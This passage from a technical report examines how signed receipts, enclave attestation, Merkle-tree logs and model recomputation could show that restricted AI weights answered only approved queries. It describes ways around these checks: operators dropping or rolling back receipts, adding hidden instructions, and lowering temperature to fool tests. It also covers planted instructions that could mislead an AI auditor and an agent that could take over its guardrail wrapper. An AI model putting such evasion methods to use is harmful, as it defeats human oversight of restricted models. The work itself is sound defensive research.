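A 64-byte signature covers all of these fields. A typical receipt takes less than a kilobyte, so the hypothetical cluster's 300,000 receipts would fit in about 300 megabytes. The verifier must check the signature before decoding any field, and must reject a receipt that contains an unknown or repeated field.

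Like any signature, this one does not show that the fields are true. Tsyrulnikov classifies 12 of the 18 possible fields as self-asserted, meaning that faulty or malicious software could put any value in them. For example, software can mark its own receipt's security mode as "production" or "evaluation", so a verifier should reject receipts marked "evaluation" but not treat "production" as evidence of security. The IETF group responsible for the underlying standard had already removed a similar field because a device's claim about its own security proves nothing.

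Even the fields that a verifier can check do not prove that the named model produced the recorded answer to the recorded request. The model hash identifies the files that the software referred to, but does not prove that the software loaded them or ran them without rounding the weights. The request and response hashes identify two pieces of text, but a receipt could pair a real question with an answer that another program wrote. The software also determines which text is hashed as the request. If it hashes a question and then adds hidden instructions before running the model, the hash will match the question even though the model answered a different prompt. A verifier can rule out these cases only by reading the measured software or by checking the answer separately.

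The software copies the measurements into the receipt and chooses which optional ones to include. On Intel's system, the registers that identify the application are optional, so a receipt's measurements could match the attestation exactly while leaving out the only value that shows which program ran. Tsyrulnikov therefore requires verifiers to decide in advance which registers must be present.

### Who holds the signing key

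How much a signature proves depends on who can use the key. In IETF's *AI Attestation Receipts* (2026), a rival draft, the issuer signs a small record that links a decision to the hash of a request, and publishes its public key. Anyone can check the record offline, and the issuer cannot later deny having signed it, which would help a court or an aggrieved customer. But if the issuer is also the operator under inspection, as in the invented case, its 300,000 receipts would be only the operator's own signed claims.

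In Tsyrulnikov's design, the approved software creates the key pair inside the enclave and keeps the secret key there. The operator can get a signature only by running that software, so a false receipt requires a flaw in the software or a break in the hardware. The verifier then has to trust the chip vendor and whoever read the source code, but no longer the operator's own account.

This holds only if the verifier can tell that the public key came from the enclave. The software therefore puts the key or a hash covering it in the attestation's free field. Amazon's Nitro Enclaves have room for the public key itself, but Intel's field has only 64 bytes. There, the software stores a hash of the signing key, the connection key, the session's nonce and a few labels, and the verifier recomputes that hash. Without this link, an attacker who had extracted a signing key from compromised software could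 obtain a clean attestation elsewhere and put that attestation's hash into forged receipts. The signature and the attestation would each pass inspection even though they were unrelated. Tsyrulnikov also forbids using the key for anything except receipts, since an attacker might otherwise pass off a signature made for another purpose as a receipt.

Receipts without this link can still be used as an ordinary signed log, but the draft forbids presenting them as evidence that an enclave did the work.

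Even a correct link fails if the signing key is stolen. Pogorelec notes that under OPAQUE's standard for releasing weights, a valid signature looks the same whether the key is still in the hardware or an attacker has extracted it. An Agentic AI Foundation article on enclave-signed records assumes that the adversary does not physically possess the machine, but the operator of a restricted model does.

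Cyntrisec built a demonstration and tested it on three cloud platforms in February 2026. Its software checks the full link from receipt to attestation to key only on Nitro. On Google's Intel machines, the receipt points to an attestation made at start-up, but the key is in a separate attestation, so Tsyrulnikov counts those receipts only as a signed log. One test ran on a machine with an H100 in confidential mode, but its receipt covers only the CPU, and the draft forbids presenting such a receipt as evidence about the GPU. The full check therefore works only on enclaves without GPUs, where even small models run very slowly.

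### What the July version leaves for later

The current draft of the format has no way to link queries. An AI agent working on one task may call a model fifty times and feed each answer into the next question, and each call would get a separate receipt with no reference to the others. Tsyrulnikov suggests that a future version could include the hash of the previous receipt in each new one. It could also hash the user's question, the system's standing instructions, retrieved documents and tool results separately, which would expose the hidden instructions described above if the software recorded its inputs accurately.

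The draft also postpones receipts for several queries at once, evidence from GPUs, and the settings that control how the model picks its next token. It covers only successful answers, so a query that the software refused leaves no receipt, though another draft deals with refusals. It does not define how to register receipts in a public log, so, as Tsyrulnikov acknowledges, an auditor who checks later cannot tell from the receipts alone when they were made or whether any are missing.

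### Linking the entries

A signature makes changes to a receipt detectable, but the operator could still delete the receipt. To make deletions detectable too, a log has to combine all its entries into one short value that the verifier can keep.

The simplest way is a hash chain, which applies the rule of the start-up register to receipts:

*h*ₙ = *H*(*h*ₙ₋₁, *r*ₙ)

Here *r*ₙ is the *n*th receipt and *h*ₙ is the chain's value after it. If the operator changes, removes or swaps any earlier receipt, every later value changes. A verifier who holds the last value can therefore detect the tampering by recomputing the chain.

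However, checking one entry means recomputing everything after it. For an entry halfway through the invented log, the operator would have to send the hashes of the 150,000 later receipts, which total 4.8 megabytes. That is tolerable for one check but wasteful for many.

A Merkle tree makes the proof much shorter. The log hashes each receipt, then repeatedly hashes the results in pairs until one value, the root, remains. Eight receipts take three rounds of pairing. To prove that the third receipt is in the tree, the operator supplies the hash of the fourth, the combined hash of the first and second, and the combined hash of the fifth to eighth. The verifier hashes the third receipt, combines that hash with the three supplied values in order, and compares the result with the root. To fake the proof, the operator would have to find two inputs with the same hash.

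Each doubling of the log adds one hash to the proof. Since 2¹⁸ is 262,144 and 2¹⁹ is 524,288, a log of 300,000 entries needs at most 19 hashes, which take up 608 bytes at 32 bytes each. The verifier needs those hashes, the receipt and the root, but not the other 299,999 entries.

The same tree can provide a consistency proof, which shows that the operator has only added entries to the log. Suppose the verifier kept the root from the end of day 29, when the log had 290,000 entries, and now receives the root for 300,000. The operator sends 14 hashes, or 448 bytes. Eight of them are the roots of blocks that together contain exactly the old entries, and the other six cover the 10,000 new ones. The verifier combines the eight and should get the old root, then combines all 14 and should get the new one. If the operator had changed or removed an old entry, no set of hashes would pass both checks.

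### Publishing the log

An append-only public log combines these proofs with publication. The best-known example is Certificate Transparency, which since 2013 has recorded the certificates that browsers use to recognise websites, so that site owners can spot certificates they never requested. The log regularly signs its root and size, together called a tree head, and anyone can request proofs against that tree head.

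A log's owner can publish tree heads and still keep two versions of the log and show them to different readers. To prevent this, Agent Record, an IETF draft on histories of AI agents, has independent witnesses countersign each tree head. A witness will not sign for both versions if it remembers the last head and requires a consistency proof before signing the next. If the verifier requires signatures from several witnesses, the owner would need to corrupt most of them. The draft describes one registry that already runs the system.

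Tsyrulnikov expects receipts to go into logs built on SCITT, an IETF architecture for publicly registering signed statements. The log would give each receipt an independent registration time, which matters because the timestamp in the receipt is weak evidence. On Nitro, for example, the enclave takes its time from the host computer, which the operator controls. Registration shows that a receipt existed by a certain time, but not when the query ran. The log also cannot be used to detect receipts that were never submitted.

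Publishing only tree heads reveals little beyond the number of entries and when they arrived. Publishing whole receipts can also expose short or predictable queries, because someone can guess a query and check the guess against the hash in the receipt.

### Dropped, reordered and rolled-back entries

An operator might withhold a receipt, present receipts out of order, or roll the enclave back to an earlier state and have it rewrite its history from there. An operator can get round each of the several existing defences if it is used on its own.

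The simplest way to detect missing receipts is to put a sequence number in each one. If the verifier receives numbers 4,001 and 4,003, it should ask about 4,002. It can also use the numbers to put shuffled receipts in order. The first version of Tsyrulnikov's draft, in March, told verifiers to check that the numbers always rose and to treat gaps as a sign of missing receipts. The July version calls the number informational only, says a gap is no reason to reject a receipt, and warns that compromised software can write any number. The count also resets whenever the software restarts. The main weakness is that an operator who drops the last 200 receipts before a restart leaves no gap and can blame a crash.

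Hash chains and Merkle trees fix the order and contents of entries only up to the latest root that the verifier holds, so the operator can still rewrite anything added since. In the invented case, an operator that sends a root once a day could rewrite up to 10,000 entries. Hourly roots would reduce this to about 417, and a root every minute to about seven. Hourly roots add up to only 720 in 30 days, or 23 kilobytes, so there is little reason to send them rarely. An operator may still falsely report a network fault to delay a root, so the parties need a rule for late roots.

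Rolling back the log is harder to prevent because an enclave usually loses its memory when it stops, so it has to save the log on the operator's disk. Encryption prevents the operator from reading or editing the saved copy, but the operator can replace it with an older one. Suppose the example log contains 115,000 entries at noon on day 12. The operator keeps a copy, lets the enclave answer 500 queries that the operator wants to hide, then restarts the enclave from the copy. The enclave continues from entry 115,001 and produces a correctly ordered log that omits the 500 queries.

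A monotonic counter, a number in hardware that software can raise but never lower, closes this gap. The enclave raises the counter each time it saves the log and stores the new value with the copy. When it restarts, it refuses any copy whose value is out of date. Confidential virtual machines generally have no lasting counter, so designers have to use a separate security chip or a remote service, which the operator may also be able to attack. The counter also does not protect against a second enclave that starts its own log. With eight machines, the verifier should expect eight streams of about 37,500 receipts, each signed with a key that it has seen in an attestation, and should compare the number of streams with the number of times the key service released the weights.

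If the verifier received a root while the 500 extra queries were in the log, it can detect their removal, because the operator cannot produce a consistency proof between that root and the shortened log. Publishing roots at short intervals therefore gives much of the same protection as the counter.

The verifier can also keep a full copy of the receipts, so that it can go on checking if the operator claims a disk failure. A root alone would let it prove that an entry had disappeared, but not recover the entry. The copy grows by only 300 megabytes a month. The receipts contain only hashes, so the operator still has to keep the queries and answers, as in Cankaya's design. Another IETF draft, on evidence of what AI agents have done, makes independent custody a general principle, because operators can alter logs that they control and that nobody else attests to.

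Tsyrulnikov lists measures against missing receipts, including compulsory submission, signed summaries of each session, and users who insist on proof that their query is in the log. An honest laboratory could refuse any answer that came without this proof, and would then notice if the operator later dropped the entry. But a customer who shared the operator's wish for secrecy would not complain. The approved software can avoid relying on complaints by withholding each answer until an outside log has countersigned the receipt. This protects even the newest entries, but it stops the service whenever the log is unreachable, so whoever runs the log can shut the service down. None of these measures can detect a query run on software that has no logging.

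### TRACE

TRACE (Trust, Runtime Attestation and Compliance Evidence) is the record format with the strongest industry support in late 2026. OPAQUE, the company behind the Weight Custody Manifest, introduced it in June. On 25 August, the Linux Foundation (2026) announced that OPAQUE had contributed the specification and that the foundation would govern it neutrally. The foundation lists AMD, Intel, Microsoft, OPAQUE and the Technology Innovation Institute (TII) in Abu Dhabi as the format's developers, but TII (2026) describes Microsoft as a supporter and the other four as founding collaborators.

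It is less clear who will do the technical work. The announcement assigned it to the Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group, but according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Linux Foundation Introduces TRACE Standard for AI Runtime Evidence* (2026), the coalition no longer appears in statements from the Linux Foundation or OPAQUE. The foundation also reports nearly 135,000 downloads of the TRACE software in ten weeks. Many downloads of this kind are automated, so the figure is weak evidence of how many organisations use the software.

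TRACE is mainly for AI agents, programs in which a model calls outside tools to carry out a task. The example record in *TRACE v0.1*, the developer preview from June, is for an agent that processes payments. It names the model and gives a hash of its weights, the enclave's type and measurement, a hash of the policy the agent ran under, the sensitivity of the data, and the origin of the software build. It also includes a verifier's judgement on the attestation, a link to a public registry, and the record's public key. The registry is an append-only Merkle log, so TRACE already provides for the public logging that AIR postpones.

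The example has no hash of any question or answer. Its transcript hash covers the agent's three tool calls. If an approved laboratory asked the invented model about enzymes and it answered without using a tool, a record in this form would show a count of zero. The record could support a claim that the right weights ran under the right policy, but it would not give the verifier 300,000 entries to open. The example also names Claude Sonnet 4.6, whose weights Anthropic does not publish, so a customer could not compute the hash in that field and would have to accept Anthropic's value.

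The reference implementation in *Hardware-attested MCP runtime* is a gateway between an agent and its tools. (MCP, the Model Context Protocol, is a common standard for connecting the two.) Software inside an enclave checks each call against a policy and adds the call and the decision to a hash chain. When the session ends, the gateway signs a record that includes the chain's root, latest value and length, so the operator cannot shorten the chain afterwards without detection. An operator who cuts the power before the session ends may avoid a signed record. The gateway can also run on an ordinary computer with a separate security chip. Its developers rate that setup as medium assurance and AMD's and Intel's enclaves as high, so a verifier has to check the platform field before relying on the rest of the record.

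The policy hash is the field most relevant to whether a query was approved. It identifies the rules the gateway applied but, as the Agentic AI Foundation article acknowledges, does not prove that they were the right rules.

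## How can a log show that a query was approved?

A policy hash can prove different things about a query, depending on how the rules behind it define approval. The rules can count a query as approved if it is on a fixed list, if an approving body has signed the request, or if its content is judged acceptable. Software can check a list or a signature exactly, but judging content takes a classifier (a program trained to sort text into categories) or a larger AI model acting as a reviewer, and both make mistakes.

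Under any of these definitions, the check should run inside the enclave, after the software decrypts the query and before the query reaches the model. An operator cannot skip the check if they have no readable copy of the weights, the key service unlocks the weights only for programs that contain the check, and someone has read the code and found no other route to the model, such as a forgotten test interface.

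The program also has to stop answering when the check fails to run. *Architectural Obsolescence of Unhardened Agentic-AI Runtimes* (2026) tests a system for running AI agents in which an external witness signs a record of every admission or refusal. With the witness switched off, the system refused everything for the rest of the run. A server for restricted weights should do the same, and it should log refusals as well as answers. The verifier could then send a few forbidden queries through a laboratory's account and check that the log shows a refusal for each.

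### A fixed list

The parties can agree on a list of allowed queries, hash each one and put the hashes into the enclave's measured configuration. When a query arrives, the software hashes it and looks for the hash in the list. If it finds a match, it sends the query to the model and records the list's hash and the match's position in the receipt. Otherwise it refuses the query and logs the refusal. The verifier has the same list, so it can repeat the lookup for all 300,000 entries in the hypothetical log without asking the operator to reveal any queries.

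An extra space in a query changes its hash, so laboratories would probably pick queries by number instead of typing them. That works for a standard set of test questions, but not for research, where nobody can list the questions in advance. Templates are a little more flexible. For example, "How stable is this enzyme at this temperature?" allows 10,000 queries if there are 200 allowed enzymes and 50 allowed temperatures. But if a blank accepts free text, the sender can write anything in it.

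*KNOX* (Duddu, Caulfield and He, 2026) applies exact matching to AI agents, which may make many tool calls for one request. It proposes a regulatory sandbox, an isolated environment in which regulators can observe an AI system before its release. A planning model reads the user's request and lists in order the tool calls the task should need. A monitor inside the enclave hashes each call the agent proposes and allows it only if the tool, parameters and position all match the plan. The log records the expected and actual calls, including blocked ones, so a regulator can recompute every decision offline. In tests with three open models, the matching made no errors.

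The tests also show how software can bypass a monitor that works perfectly. A tool that is already running can ask the operating system directly to open a file or a network connection, without going through the monitor. On 100 test cases, the monitor alone stopped 74% of violations, and restrictions in the operating system stopped the rest. But the software sets these restrictions for each request, after the hardware has taken its measurement, so the attestation alone cannot show that they were in place. Duddu and colleagues leave this gap for future work.

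KNOX also assumes an honest user. Its plan follows from the user's request, so a match shows that the agent did what the user asked, but not that the rule allowed the request.

### A signature on each request

Signatures suit a rule that limits who may use the model. The body that administers the rule issues each approved laboratory a certificate listing the laboratory's public key, its permitted topics and an expiry date. For every query, the laboratory signs the query's hash together with the hash of the weights, the time and a single-use number. The enclave checks the certificate and the signature, rejects any query whose number it has seen before, and copies the signature into the receipt. Without the single-use number, the operator could resubmit old queries to make idle GPUs look busy.

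The verifier needs only the receipts and the laboratories' public keys to check these approvals. At 64 bytes each, the 300,000 signatures in the example take up about 19 megabytes, and an ordinary computer can check them in about a minute. The signatures are stronger evidence than anything the enclave signs, because the laboratories hold the signing keys. An operator who broke into the enclave could run an unapproved query without logging it, but could not forge an approval for it.

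The signature can come from someone other than the user. Gloria Z suggests a separate authorisation service whose signature unlocks the model, so that neither the operator nor the auditor has to link a person's identity to a query. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025), which is about giving AI to cyber defenders, proposes blocking requests for software exploits from most users but allowing them from authenticated security researchers, with extra logging. All four providers that Ansari surveyed already control access by customer, though for their own purposes and not to convince an inspector.

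A signature shows that the holder of a key approved a request, but it shows little about what the request says. The approving body could read every query before signing it, but at two minutes each, the 10,000 daily queries in the invented case would take 333 hours, a full day's work for about 42 people. In practice the body would sign whole projects in advance or let software read the queries, which only moves the judgement of content elsewhere. Agents add a further problem, since one signed request may lead to fifty model calls that nobody signed. The laboratory could instead sign a plan like KNOX's, if the task is predictable enough to plan in advance.

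### A classifier inside the enclave

For a rule about content, the enclave can run a classifier on each query and pass or refuse the query by comparing the score with a threshold. The receipt needs to include the classifier's hash, the threshold, the score and the decision. The measurement shows that the approved program was loaded, and the verifier can open sampled entries and rerun the same classifier on them. Unlike the other two checks, this one requires access to the text.

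The threshold matters as much as the classifier, because an operator who raised it for an hour could let everything through. The policy field in Tsyrulnikov's receipts does not prevent this, since it is text the operator chooses. *The Invisible Editorial Layer* (2026) proposes that a system commit to a hash of its active filtering policy and keep a signed, tamper-evident log of every change to it. The check should also be separate from the model's trained refusals, because further training can remove them, as Ansari notes.

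Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026) built a working version of such a check in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*. A guardrail is a filter on what an AI system receives, says or does, and the check addresses the risk that a developer advertises a public guardrail but doesn't run it. The enclave loads a wrapper program that contains the guardrail, and the hardware measures the wrapper. The developer loads the agent only after this measurement, so the agent can stay private. All the agent's messages and tool calls pass through the wrapper. For each response, the hardware signs an attestation containing the wrapper's measurement and a hash of the query and response. The user then compares the measurement with one computed from the public code.

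The team tested this by changing a line of the guardrail's code ten times, a byte of the attestation 100 times and the response 100 times. Verification failed every time, as it should. These tests check that the pieces fit together, but they are not serious attacks on the enclave. Running in the enclave slowed the guardrail and the agent by 25% to 38%, and each attestation took another tenth of a second. The machine cost $0.192 an hour, about 18 times as much as the small server that would otherwise be enough, mostly because the whole enclave has to fit in memory.

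Jin and colleagues warn against treating their proof as proof of safety, and their measurements support the warning. Llama Guard 3, an open classifier for harmful content, caught only 54% of the unsafe messages in their test set, and only 59% of the messages it marked unsafe were unsafe. Because the guardrail is public, a dishonest developer can also test wordings on it until one gets through. The agent, which the hardware does not measure, might also take over the wrapper if it can run commands inside the enclave. Jin and colleagues suggest letting the developer supply only text instructions.

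The prototype would need changes before it could guard restricted weights. Both the classifier and the agent's main model ran on outside services that the enclave called over the internet, so the attestation covers the calls but not what those services computed. In the version for chat platforms, the signed hash also leaves out the user's query, so it cannot show that the query was approved.

### Reviewers that answer in one word

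A larger AI model can assess a request's context as well as its wording. KNOX uses one for privacy law, where exact matching doesn't help. The software describes each disclosure by its sender, its recipient, the person concerned, the type of information and the condition under which the sender shares it. For example, a hospital may send a patient's laboratory results to an insurer for payment, but it may not be allowed to send them to a marketing firm. The reviewing model reads the description and the law, then returns "compliant", "non-compliant" or "not applicable". Cases marked "not applicable" go to a person.

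In a test with 75 violations and 75 lawful disclosures, this reviewer blocked 82% to 100% of the violations and allowed 90% to 96% of the lawful disclosures, depending on which model ran the agent. Duddu and colleagues report that their checks add less than 1% overhead, but that figure includes only hashing, signing and record-keeping, not the time the reviewing model takes to read each case. They acknowledge that their evidence for the reviewer's accuracy is empirical and suggest that regulators test the reviewer on their own cases.

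The reviewer can also check queries later, using records that the verifier must not see. *Agentic Witnessing* (Rowstron, 2026) describes an AI auditor in an enclave that reads one party's private files and answers another party's questions with only "true", "false", "unsure" or "error". In the invented case, the files would be the stored queries, and the verifier might ask whether any of yesterday's queries from one laboratory concerned something other than enzymes. With four possible answers, each reply carries at most two bits, so a limit of 40 questions caps what the verifier can learn at 80 bits, which is too little to extract a cryptographic key or a stretch of text.

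Before the audit begins, the owner hashes every file and signs the list of hashes. The auditor checks each file it reads against that list, and both sides add every request and reply to a hash chain. The auditor and the owner both sign each verdict.

Rowstron tried the method on the public code of 21 published computer science papers, treating the code as private. The experiments emulated the enclave, and the auditor sent the files to an outside service, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, so they test the auditor's judgement and not the security of the design. The questions included whether the code implemented the paper and whether the paper's results came from the code. When the verifier had the right paper, 37 of the 42 answers were "yes", and the other five looked correct on inspection. When the verifier had a paper chosen at random from the other 20, all 42 answers were "no".

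Vaguer questions gave less stable answers. The verifier also asked whether the code looked complete, whether it was of production quality and whether its cryptography was correct. Those answers should not depend on which paper the verifier holds, yet 18 of the 63 (29%) changed between the two runs. (Rowstron reports under 20%, which is right only if the total includes the two questions about the paper.) In one case the auditor reported that the code seemed complete, while a second AI tool with full access found that the source files were empty skeletons. Later models probably make fewer such mistakes, but the question "was this query for a permitted kind of research?" is more like the vague questions than the precise ones.

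The files can also contain instructions to the auditor, such as a comment telling it to ignore errors. Rowstron considers it infeasible to keep such text out, because the auditor has to read the files to judge them. The design relies on deterrence instead. The owner must plant the text before the audit begins, cannot alter it afterwards, and countersigns a transcript that proves it was there. This might deter a company that could end up in court. The deterrent is weaker against a state, because the verifier receives the full transcript encrypted and can read it only if the owner supplies the key. The verifier can ask the auditor whether the files contain planted instructions, but an auditor misled by them may well answer no. The experiments did not include such an attack.

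Anyone who writes a query can put false claims in an inference log, for instance by describing a forbidden request as a licensed safety exercise. Ordinary laboratories will sometimes truthfully describe their requests the same way. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes great promise in an AI system that both sides trust to check complicated properties in private, but only if AI develops favourably.

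### One violation among 10,000 queries

Even an accurate reviewer produces mostly false alarms when violations are rare. Suppose one of the 10,000 daily queries in the invented case breaks the rule, and a classifier catches 90% of violations and wrongly flags 1% of permitted queries. On an average day it flags 0.9 real violations and about 100 permitted queries, so fewer than one flag in a hundred is correct. If a person needs ten minutes to check each flag, the work takes about 17 hours a day.

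The result depends mainly on the false-alarm rate, as the table shows for the same single violation and the same 90% detection.

| Permitted queries wrongly flagged | False alarms per day | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,000 | 0.1% |
| 4% | 400 | 0.2% |
| 1% | 100 | 0.9% |
| 0.5% | 50 | 1.8% |
| 0.01% | 1 | 47% |

KNOX's reviewer raises false alarms on 4% to 10% of lawful disclosures, which puts it in the top two rows. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) gives a rate of around 0.5% for Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, which screen for dangerous content. For half the flags to be right, the false-alarm rate would have to be about one in 11,000.

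A second reviewer can check the queries that the first one flags. If it were equally accurate and made its mistakes independently, about one false alarm a day would remain and 45% of the remaining flags would be correct, but the pair would miss 19% of violations instead of 10%. Independence is an optimistic assumption, since wording that misleads one language model often misleads another. Gloria Z suggests that a second private system handle the flagged queries, so that people read fewer of them.

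Checking random entries is not enough, because it can easily miss rare violations. If 30 of the month's 300,000 entries were violations, opening 300 at random would have about a 3% chance of including one, by the formula that Cankaya uses for sampling. For a 95% chance, the verifier would have to open about a tenth of the log.

Screening works much better against large-scale abuse. If an approved laboratory sent 500 forbidden queries a day, the same 1% classifier would flag 450 of them along with 95 permitted ones, so more than four in five flags would be correct. The verifier would notice the jump from 100 flags a day to 545 even before reading the flagged queries. A laboratory that knows this and wants to cheat will send few forbidden queries and word them carefully.

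Cankaya points out that a verifier can screen the stored text again with newer software, so an operator who cheats has to guess what later classifiers will detect. This helps only if the operator must keep the queries for years, and it finds violations long after the answers have been released.

### When the text is allowed and the purpose is not

Wybitul gives the example of a question about which features of viral surface proteins human antibodies recognise. A vaccine researcher needs the answer, and so does someone who wants to alter a virus so that antibodies miss it. If both type the same words, the hashes are identical, and any deterministic classifier that reads only the text returns the same verdict, which is wrong for one of them. A better classifier cannot solve this, because the text does not contain the information needed to tell the two cases apart.

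Safety systems often try to infer a query's purpose from the rest of the conversation, but the user writes that too and could fake it. Wybitul proposes requiring credentials that are hard to fake. A classifier would sort requests into categories, and each sensitive category would require its own credential, perhaps an identity check for gene-editing protocols and a biosafety certificate for viral surface proteins. Users without the credential would be refused. This would keep out most unverified users, but it would also tie real identities to requests and shut out researchers in countries that don't issue biosafety certificates.

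Suppose that one of the three approved laboratories in the invented case sends 40 permitted questions over a month, and that the answers together show how to change a protein for a forbidden purpose. Wybitul calls this a decomposition attack and expects credentials to make it much harder. That is true for outsiders, but an approved laboratory already has the credential. A reviewer is more likely to detect the attack by reading all 40 questions together than by reading each alone, but honest work on the same protein might produce nearly the same questions. The laboratory could also split the questions with another approved laboratory, so the reviewer would need the records of all three.

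The rule can require the laboratory to state a purpose and sign it, for example by attaching the number of a registered project to each query. The verifier can then check that the project exists, that it covers the topic, and that the laboratory has not sent 4,000 queries for a project that needed 200. These checks don't prove that the stated purpose is the real one, but a laboratory hiding misuse would have to sign a false statement, which matters if an employee later reports it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* rates interviews and whistleblower programmes as likely to be effective for a wide range of claims, and claims about purpose seem a natural addition. Purchase records and laboratory notebooks could also help.

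Rule-makers can avoid the problem by defining approval as a procedure. A query might count as approved if a registered laboratory signed it, it carried a valid project number, and a named version of the classifier passed it. A verifier can check the signature and project number for every entry, but to check the classifier's verdict it must either trust the enclave or rerun the classifier. A forbidden use that satisfies the procedure would still count as approved. If the rule requires only that queries be "for civilian research", investigators can use the names, dates and texts in the log, but they have to judge for themselves whether anyone broke the rule.

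## Can a logged answer be checked by running the model again?

A verifier can check the restricted model's answers by running the model a second time, which is called recomputation. The verifier picks a log entry, obtains the question and answer whose hashes it contains, runs the committed weights on the question and compares the two answers. If the operator used a smaller model, added hidden instructions or made the answer up, the comparison should expose it, even if the enclave's signature is valid. The rerun needs the weights, so it has to happen on a machine that both the verifier and the operator accept. A zero-knowledge proof would avoid the second run but require far more computation.

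The verifier also needs to know how the software chose each token, because it usually adds some randomness to the model's scores for the possible next tokens so that answers vary. In a common method, it computes

*z*ᵢ = *s*ᵢ + *T* × *g*ᵢ

for every token *i* and picks the token with the highest total. Here *s*ᵢ is the model's score, *g*ᵢ is a random number, and *T* is the temperature, a setting that controls how much the randomness counts. A program generates the random numbers from a starting value called the seed, so anyone with the seed can generate them again. The log therefore has to contain the seed and the temperature, which Tsyrulnikov's receipts leave out.

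The operator should not be free to choose the seed, because it could try a thousand seeds and log the one that gave the answer it preferred. The software could instead derive the seed from the single-use number that a laboratory signs with each query.

### One pass over the finished answer

Generating the whole answer again and comparing it with the log is slow, and the comparison is only useful up to the first difference. If the logged answer begins "The enzyme is" and the rerun begins "The enzyme remains", the two texts continue from different openings, so there is no point in comparing the rest.

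In *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen et al., 2025), the verifier gives the model the question and the logged answer together as one text. The model then computes the scores for the next token at every position at once. The scores for the 200th token of the answer depend on the question and the 199 logged tokens before it, as they did when the answer was generated. The verifier adds the seeded random numbers to the scores at each position and checks whether the logged token has the highest total. A mismatch at one position doesn't affect later ones, because their scores are still computed from the logged text.

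Checking a logged 500-token answer takes one pass through the model, while generating it takes about 500. The amount of arithmetic is similar, but checking is faster because a GPU that generates one token at a time spends much of its time waiting for data from memory. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) puts the speedup at three to five times.

### Why honest runs differ

Two runs with the same weights, question and seed often give different answers, because computers round numbers and the order in which they add them can vary. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and has to add 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts from the left, 100.4 rounds to 100, and adding the second 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 100.8, which rounds to 101. A GPU adds thousands of numbers in parallel groups, and the grouping depends on the chip, the software and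 the shape of the data. The resulting differences are tiny, but they can change which token the model picks when two tokens have nearly the same score.

The shape of the data depends on the batch size, the number of queries the server handles together, which rises and falls with demand. According to *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026), the AI company Thinking Machines Lab showed in September 2025 that changes in batch size were the main reason for differing answers. Karvonen and colleagues cite the company's test of a Qwen model with 235 billion parameters, which gave 80 different answers when asked the same question 1,000 times with the randomness turned off.

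*MarginGate* (2026) found that changing the batch size altered between 0.32% and 0.59% of tokens in two small Llama models, counting only positions where the two texts had matched up to that point. If such changes are spread evenly, between 80% and 95% of honest 500-token answers would contain at least one.

Software updates can have larger effects. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) found that a model's internal values differed by 1% to 5% between versions 11.8 and 12.1 of CUDA, NVIDIA's software for running calculations on its GPUs. A later update, from 12.8 to 12.9, changed nothing on the chip tested.

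A verifier who demanded identical text would therefore accuse nearly every honest operator. The verifier can either tolerate small differences or have the operator control or record everything that affects the rounding.

### Tolerating small differences

*DiFR* allows for small rounding differences. For each position, the verifier computes the gap between the highest total and the logged token's total, which is zero if the logged token has the highest total. Rounding is a likely cause of a small gap, but a large gap suggests a different calculation. The verifier caps extreme gaps, averages all the gaps over many tokens and compares the average with a threshold learned from honest runs.

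Karvonen and colleagues tested this on Llama 3.1 8B and two Qwen models with 8 and 30 billion parameters. They generated up to 512 tokens for each of 2,000 prompts, using honest set-ups that differed in GPU type, number of GPUs and serving software. They then changed one thing at a time, for example by rounding the weights to four bits or using the wrong seed.

Over 98% of tokens reportedly matched the verifier's choice. That holds for most honest set-ups, but the detailed results range from 95% to 100%. The match rate alone is a poor test, because most tokens in ordinary text are nearly certain to be chosen. Between 76% and 85% of tokens still matched with the wrong seed, and 92% or 93% matched with four-bit weights.

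The size of the gaps separates the cases much better. For the 30-billion-parameter model, the test distinguished four-bit weights from honest runs with an AUC above 0.999 after 300 output tokens. AUC is the probability that the test gives a random altered sample a more suspicious score than a random honest one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Over only the thresholds that flagged fewer than 1% of honest samples, the AUC was 0.977 at 300 tokens and 1.000 at 1,000. The samples mixed tokens from many answers, so a single predictable answer of 300 tokens may give weaker evidence.

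The seed makes the check much harder to cheat. Without it, a verifier can only check whether the answer is about as probable as the model's answers usually are. Rounding the weights makes the answers slightly less probable on average, but the operator can lower the temperature until the average is right again. When the team tried this, the test without the seed did barely better than guessing, while the seeded test still worked.

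The more variation between honest runs the verifier accepts, the less it can detect. When the verifier accepted several GPU types for the 30-billion-parameter model, *DiFR*'s main test could not reliably detect a temperature of 1.1 in place of 1.0, even with 10,000 tokens. It could when the verifier used the same GPUs and software as the operator. An agreement could therefore specify the hardware and software for the restricted model. The operator might also have to give up speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts tokens and the large one accepts or rejects them. *DiFR* sketches a check for that method but does not test it.

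The team also tested the method on five public providers of Llama 3.1 8B, with sampling randomness turned off. Two gave answers close to those expected from the advertised model, and three diverged more. Two of those three used an older prompt template with a different system prompt, which probably explains much of the difference. An operator of restricted weights could fail a check for the same innocent reason, so the log has to record the exact text that reached the model.

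### Fingerprints from inside the model

Tokens are a coarse signal, because a match does not show how close the scores were. An operator can supply better evidence by saving some of the numbers that the model computes internally. *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) describes an early method of this kind. Every 32 tokens, the software takes the 128 largest values from the model's last layer, because rounding disturbs these least, and packs them into a 258-byte fingerprint. The verifier makes one pass over the finished text, recomputes the values and counts how many of the 128 differ in order of magnitude. The answer fails if more than 38 do, or if the remaining digits differ too much.

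Across three models of about 8 to 10 billion parameters, two GPU types and three versions of the attention software, honest runs produced at most 28 mismatches among the 128 values compared. Checking an answer against a different model produced at least 125 mismatches. Adding hidden instructions to the prompt, including a short one telling the model to praise tacos, produced at least 67. The method made no errors in these tests, but it could barely separate 16-bit from 8-bit calculation, and the team thinks very small changes to the weights or prompt would be hard to detect.

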